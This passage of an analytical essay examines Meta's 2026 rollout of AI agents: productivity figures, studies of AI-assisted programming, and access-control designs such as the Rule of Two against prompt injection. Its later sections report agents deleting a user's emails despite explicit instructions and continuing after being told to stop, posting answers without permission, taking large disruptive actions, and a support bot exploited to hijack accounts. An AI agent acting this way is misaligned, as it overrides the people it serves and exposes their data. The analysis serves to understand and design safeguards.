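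The trial would need a manageable number of questions. If the staff and the agent are both right or both wrong on 72% of questions, only the staff are right on 18%, and only the agent is right on 10%, about 340 questions would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the staff's advantage at the usual level of statistical significance. That would take eight months at ten questions a week.

Testing for flattery requires a separate comparison. In a random half of the questions, Zuckerberg would add what he expected to hear, such as "I assume Heron is still on track for June." The reviewers could then see how much accuracy falls when he reveals his opinion, and whether it falls further for the agent or for his vice-presidents. No published experiment seems to have tested both an agent and executives in this way at the same company.

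Unwelcome news is harder to measure because often nobody asks for it. The reviewers could list every serious delay, fault or overspend that came to light during the trial and find out when an employee first knew about it. They would then count the days until the agent warned Zuckerberg and the days until a manager did. They would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise an agent that warned him about everything would get the best score.

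To find out whether employees change what they write when the agent can read it, Meta could let the agent read chats in some randomly chosen units and only official documents in others, and tell employees which applied to them. An outside survey firm would ask engineers each month, in confidence, when they expected their product to ship. If the gap between the dates they gave the firm and the dates they wrote at work grew faster in the units whose chats the agent could read, the agent's access would be making its sources less accurate.

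## Whether Meta's agents delivered more product, and what went wrong

Meta has published no test of Zuckerberg's own agent, but it counted what its engineers produced once they had coding agents. Katie Paul's August investigation for Reuters made four of those counts public, each comparing 2026 with a year earlier.

| Measure | Change in a year | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% | Post by Andrew Bosworth, June |
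| Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% | Same post |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% | Internal posts |
| Time employees spent resolving them | +70% | Internal posts |

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the first two figures to a post that Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wrote in early June. The people who wrote the other posts remain unnamed. TechSpot and Politis give the last figure as 70%, but SmarterArticles' blog post *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) has "as much as 70 per cent", which would make 70% an upper limit.

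Meta declined to comment on the data, according to The Next Web, so outsiders don't know which months the figures cover or what Meta counts as a feature or a major incident. At least the first two figures came from Bosworth, who ran the AI programme, rather than from one of its opponents. He may have meant the 36% as good news.

### Why 220 and 36 do not make a conversion rate

SmarterArticles divides 36 by 220 and concludes that each extra unit of work produced led to only about a sixth of a unit of extra work delivered. That ratio can't be calculated from two growth rates without the starting amounts.

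If Meta made 1,000 infrastructure changes and released 200 feature changes in the earlier year, it would have made 3,200 and released 272 a year later. That is about 3 extra feature changes for every 100 extra infrastructure changes (72 against 2,200). If Meta had started with 1,000 of each, it would have released 360 extra feature changes, or about 16 for every 100, which is the blog's one sixth. Meta has not published its starting numbers, so the actual ratio can't be calculated.

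The two figures count changes to different things, so even with those numbers, the result would not be a conversion rate. An engineer can change the infrastructure by making a database cheaper to run, without giving users a new feature. Adding a button to Instagram does release a feature, but it may not require any change to the infrastructure.

### Where the extra code may have gone

Writing code is only part of releasing a feature. Someone also has to decide what to build, design it, review the code, test it and launch it. Suppose coding makes up 40% of the work and agents make it 3.2 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The work per feature falls to 0.6 + 0.4/3.2 = 0.725 of its old level, so the same people can release 1/0.725 = 1.38 times as many features.

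That is close to Meta's 36%, even though the agents in the example do their part well. The match could be a coincidence, because the 40% is made up and making 220% more changes is not the same as coding 3.2 times as fast. But the extra code could be useful and the gap could still be this large. Jagjit Chawla also observed that product managers were becoming the bottleneck at Meta, which fits this explanation.

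Some teams also wrote code they did not expect to release. In 2025 the product executive Ime Archibong started a pilot with five pods, each with two or three engineers and a designer. TechSpot reports that they built prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans. Archibong compared the approach to a fast break in basketball, which "lets you take more shots". A team that builds five prototypes and releases one is working as Archibong asked, even though it writes far more code per released feature.

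Incentives probably account for part of the gap too. Meta set targets for AI-written code and considered employees' use of AI in performance reviews, and an engineer can easily split one change into three. According to The Information, Maher Saba, who leads Applied AI, also asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's own coding agent, so that their corrections could improve its models. He seems to have asked after Bosworth wrote his post, so the request can't explain the 220%, but it could inflate newer figures.

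The layoffs explain less than they seem to, because Bosworth wrote his post only about two weeks after them. Unless he compared very short periods, they can have affected only the last part of the period he described. They must still have delayed features, since some engineering units had lost up to 30% of their staff by the end of May.

### A large gain, but too small for the plan

The Next Web wrote that the agents were producing "volume rather than value". That is too harsh if the agents caused most of the 36% increase in features, which is a lot in one year for a company of Meta's size. But Meta could have planned more launches anyway, or changed how it counts them.

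The 36% figure looks poor only when compared with Meta's reorganisation plan. If a team shrinks by 60% and still does all its old work, each remaining person must produce 2.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.4). If every employee produced 36% more, a team could shrink by about 26% (1 − 1/1.36) and release as many features as before.

This is close to the overall cut of 25% or more that a human-resources executive had projected, so the data did not rule out large layoffs, but they did make the 60% scenarios look unrealistic. In the example above, even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 67%, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

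### More incidents, and more time spent on them

The figures are ambiguous about whether the agents are to blame, although the rise in incidents seems to support those who think so. If incidents rose by 40% while infrastructure changes rose by 220%, the number of incidents per change fell by more than half (1.4 ÷ 3.2 = 0.44). That may only be because agents make smaller changes, each of which can do less damage. The number of incidents per feature hardly changed, because Meta's feature releases rose in about the same proportion as incidents (1.4 ÷ 1.36 = 1.03).

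If the total time rose by 70% and the number of incidents by 40%, the average incident took about 21% longer to resolve (1.7 ÷ 1.4 = 1.21). Engineers might need longer to fix code that an agent wrote and nobody on the team fully understands. They would also need longer if the colleague who knew the system had moved to data labelling.

SmarterArticles argues that Meta's productivity gain was not real and that the work had only moved to the people who clean up afterwards. Whether that is right depends on how much of engineers' time incidents took before. If they took 5%, a 70% rise would bring this to 8.5%, a small loss compared with 36% more features. If they took 20%, the rise would bring it to 34%, a serious loss. This calculation leaves out the harm to users when a service fails or their data leaks.

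Infrastructure teams warned about reliability as early as March, two months before the layoffs, so staff shortages can't have caused all the trouble. Gergely Orosz attributes a later series of embarrassing outages to the layoffs and transfers, which is consistent with the earlier warnings.

### What Zuckerberg admitted in July

At a staff meeting on 2 July, Zuckerberg said that for at least four months the development of agents had not "accelerated in the way that we expected", and that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet". Reuters reported the remarks from a recording, and The Jerusalem Post carried the report as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*.

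Zuckerberg was talking about how fast agents were improving rather than how good they were, so he could have been disappointed even if they were useful and steadily getting better. When he and his executives planned the restructuring in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and his top people worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. They seem to have designed the company around the agents they expected to have by the summer.

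Meta's mouse-tracking programme, one of its attempts to improve its agents, had angered employees and had apparently not yet made the agents any better. Bosworth told the same meeting that, according to a review, no employee data from the programme had gone into AI training.

Zuckerberg expected Meta to see more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months. In *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, Wheatley (2026) took this to mean towards the end of the year. He also noted that the shopping agents Zuckerberg had talked about in January had not appeared on Facebook or Instagram.

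### The forecast in early December

Three to six months from 2 July is early October to early January, so about a month remains. The term "AI investments" is also vague. It could include better advertising, a consumer app or faster engineers, and Meta could do well on the first two while its pods achieved very little.

In Meta's third-quarter results in October, Zuckerberg said the investments were "paying off" and that the company was "seeing velocity across the board". He pointed to the launches of Muse, the consumer agent, and Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model. Meta released both with a smaller workforce. But he gave no new count of features, and a company can complete a few important launches by putting most of its effort into them, without becoming more productive overall.

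Meta was also trying to reduce faults. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to write tests for code changes before they join the shared codebase. By late October Meta was running it at full scale. If it works, engineers would have less checking to do by hand, which could ease one of the bottlenecks behind the gap between code and features. Its effect on major incidents is not yet public.

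Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by the agent. One employee usually got fishing weather and tide times from Muse. In November it also sent him two bank balances, though he had never shared his bank account or discussed banking with it.

Meta's spokesman called the cases "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations, which the company had already dealt with. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to other people or whether the agent had made them up.

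Decent evidence suggests that Meta's AI work is producing products people use, since about a quarter of those with Muse accounts return to it each day. Nothing published since July shows whether the agents inside the company have closed the gap Bosworth described. The most useful news would be an update to his two figures, with the starting numbers.

### What other studies of programmers found

Meta's figures compare one year with another, so they cannot separate the effect of agents from other changes. Researchers can isolate the effect of AI in experiments by choosing at random who uses it or for which tasks.

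The largest experiment tested a much simpler tool, an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Developers randomly given access to the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. Less experienced developers gained the most. The trials began in 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in common use.

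METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, got a very different result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

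The mistake METR's developers made is a good reason to distrust impressions of productivity, including those of Meta's staff. In August Bosworth told employees to stop citing AI gains as a reason for time off, so some of them evidently felt, perhaps rightly, that they were working faster.

The slowdown METR measured is out of date because its developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's tests, 3.7 Sonnet had about an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. As of late 2026, the best models often finish tasks that would take a day or more.

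METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, starting in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both results were uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. This kind of experiment depends on people willing to work without agents, and they become harder to find as agents improve.

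Studies without random assignment can cover whole companies. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) compared companies that already used the coding tool Cursor with others that did not, before and after Cursor made its agent the default. After the change, the Cursor users accepted 39% more code changes than the comparison would have predicted. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but their review time rose by 91%.

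Faros found the same pattern as Meta, with a big increase in code and a much smaller one in finished work. The longer reviews may explain the gap, since people still had to read what the AI wrote. But teams that adopt AI eagerly may differ from others in many ways, and Faros sells software to companies worried about this problem.

The extra speed may also fade. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared about 800 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The amount of new code in the projects using Cursor rose sharply for a month or two and then returned to normal, but their code stayed more complex and produced more warnings from automatic checks. If something similar happened at Meta, the incidents could continue after the extra output had stopped. Better models may write cleaner code than those of 2025 and can repair old code, so this result may be out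 of date as well.

Together, these studies make a gain of about a third believable for a company that adopted agents in 2025 and early 2026. None found people producing 2.5 times as much. Bosworth's figures date from June, and stronger models have come out since, so Meta's engineers may now be getting more from their agents.

### When agents did the wrong thing

Four cases from the first half of 2026 are public in enough detail to discuss what went wrong, which the incident count does not describe. They have less in common than the phrase "rogue agent" suggests.

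In February, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails. She had clearly told it not to, and it continued after she ordered it to stop, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The agent later produced an apology for breaking her rules. No data leaked.

*Meta grapples with rogue AI after massive internal data leak* explains that in a long session the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and the condensed version can leave out an instruction such as "don't delete". This is the likely cause in Yue's case, where that instruction was apparently the only thing protecting her emails.

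The March case began when an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. Another engineer asked an agent to analyse the question, and it posted an answer without his permission. The employee who followed the agent's bad advice exposed large amounts of company and user data for two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it, according to Ammon News. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said it had found no misuse of the data.

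Meta's spokeswoman said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response". Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* adds that the employee knew the answer came from a bot. A person made the change that exposed the data, and he could have made the same mistake after reading a colleague's bad advice. But posting the answer was an action, and the engineer who had asked for the analysis had no chance to catch the error first.

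Much less is known about the third case. An internal post in April warned that agents without enough oversight were performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". The published extracts do not identify the systems affected or describe the damage. SmarterArticles changed "disruptive" to "destructive", which suggests permanent loss, but a disruptive action could be as mild as a flood of unnecessary jobs that slows everyone's work. The phrase about humans is more worrying, because an engineer would get tired or suspicious long before repeating a mistake ten thousand times.

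In June, hackers abused Meta's new AI support bot to take over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. Gergely Orosz writes that anyone's account had been vulnerable. Of the four incidents, only this one involved outsiders deliberately exploiting an agent. The bot served customers, so the incident is poor evidence about Meta's coding agents.

Other companies have had similar trouble. The Decoder reports that code changes made by agents contributed to a 13-hour outage of an Amazon Web Services tool in December 2025.

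### What limits on access would have changed

Meta already had a rule for such situations, the *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025. It is mainly a defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in text that it will read. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in any one session: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does.

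The table applies the rule to the agents whose powers are known well enough, including Zuckerberg's.

| Agent | Reads untrusted text | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Can change things or send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's email agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent on the internal forum | Not as far as reported | Probably | Yes |
| Instagram support bot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Muse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
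| CEO agent | Unknown | Yes | Not reported |

The rule would have made the biggest difference at Instagram. The bot took requests from strangers and could affect who controlled an account, so it needed an independent check before it did anything important. Either Meta had no such check or the check failed. A working check would have made customers wait longer for help, but that is much less harmful than losing an account.

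Yue's agent also had all three properties, because anyone can send an email. Her instruction not to delete was a limit, but it existed only in the text the model was working from. If the mail service had refused to delete anything until she confirmed, the model could have lost the instruction without deleting her emails. Giving the agent permission to read and label emails, but not to delete them, would also have worked.

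The rule would probably have allowed the agent in the March case. It had read a colleague's question, not an attacker's message, and its answer was wrong. Meta acknowledges in its guidance that the rule is not enough to prevent agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. It would have helped if the software had held the answer until the engineer approved it, or had required a second person to approve any change that widened access to user data. The second safeguard is better because it also catches bad advice from humans.

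The disruptive actions in April are a reason to limit how much an agent can change before someone checks the result. An agent allowed to change only 20 machines before a check can do little harm even if it is completely wrong. Engineers have long released risky changes in small stages for this reason.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued more generally that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*). He also argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

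This covers the March and April cases better than the Rule of Two does, because it assumes that an agent can do damage without an attacker. Companies don't let even a talented employee change access to user data alone on his first day. Yue's experience shows why people need a way to stop an agent that doesn't depend on the agent. Hers didn't stop when she told it to, but cutting off its access to the mail service would have worked whatever the model did next.

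Muse shows that, under both approaches, people may not know what they have allowed. One employee received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving Muse access to other apps. Paul worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to reproduce this. They found that the agent could reach such messages through broad permissions from its initial setup, without using Meta's tool for connecting apps. Meta's spokesman said Muse can reach other apps only with users' explicit permission. Both statements can be true if users agree to more than they realise.

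### The price for an agent meant to read everything

These limits interfere little with a support bot, which needs to see only one customer's account at a time. They interfere more with a CEO agent, because its usefulness depends on reading what other people in the company know. It therefore needs access to private data, so under the Rule of Two it can have only one of the other two properties unless someone supervises it.

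An agent that reads text from outsiders should not be able to act alone. Under that rule, the agent in the invented Heron example could read the battery supplier's email about the missed delivery, but it could not ask the engineer what the delay meant. As a rough measure of the loss, in the earlier calculation an agent that only searched records delivered about 50% of warnings to the chief executive, and one that could also question engineers delivered 64%. An agent like My Claw, which can contact colleagues for its owner, would lose much of its purpose.

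Zuckerberg could approve each message himself. But if the agent drafted 30 a day and he spent a minute on each, that would take half an hour, perhaps more than the agent saved him. Approving them without reading them would delay the messages without adding any protection. An assistant could check them instead, but then another person would see what he was asking about.

The agent could instead keep its ability to send messages but ignore everything written outside Meta. It would then miss suppliers' emails, customers' complaints and most of the web, where a chief executive might find news that his staff would rather not pass on. The separation would also never be complete, because employees constantly paste outside text into their documents.

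A better compromise is to split the work between two sessions. The first reads everything but can only write an answer for Zuckerberg. If he wants to follow up, he approves a short question, and a second session that has seen only that question sends it. He would have to check only the few messages that mattered to him, but the agent could no longer pursue a long chain of questions on its own overnight.

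Treating the agent as an insider is also a problem because companies normally give insiders only the access their job requires, and this agent's job could require almost anything. Meta could limit the agent's access for each question, so that a question about Heron opened only Heron's files. A mistake or an attack would then expose much less. But the agent would also miss patterns across teams, which a chief executive is supposed to notice. If a supplier had let down both Heron and another product, for example, the agent wouldn't see the warning in the other product's files.

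If Zuckerberg's agent only retrieves information, using Nadella's stop control on it would waste a few minutes of searching. Interrupting an agent halfway through changing a thousand machines can leave them in an inconsistent state.
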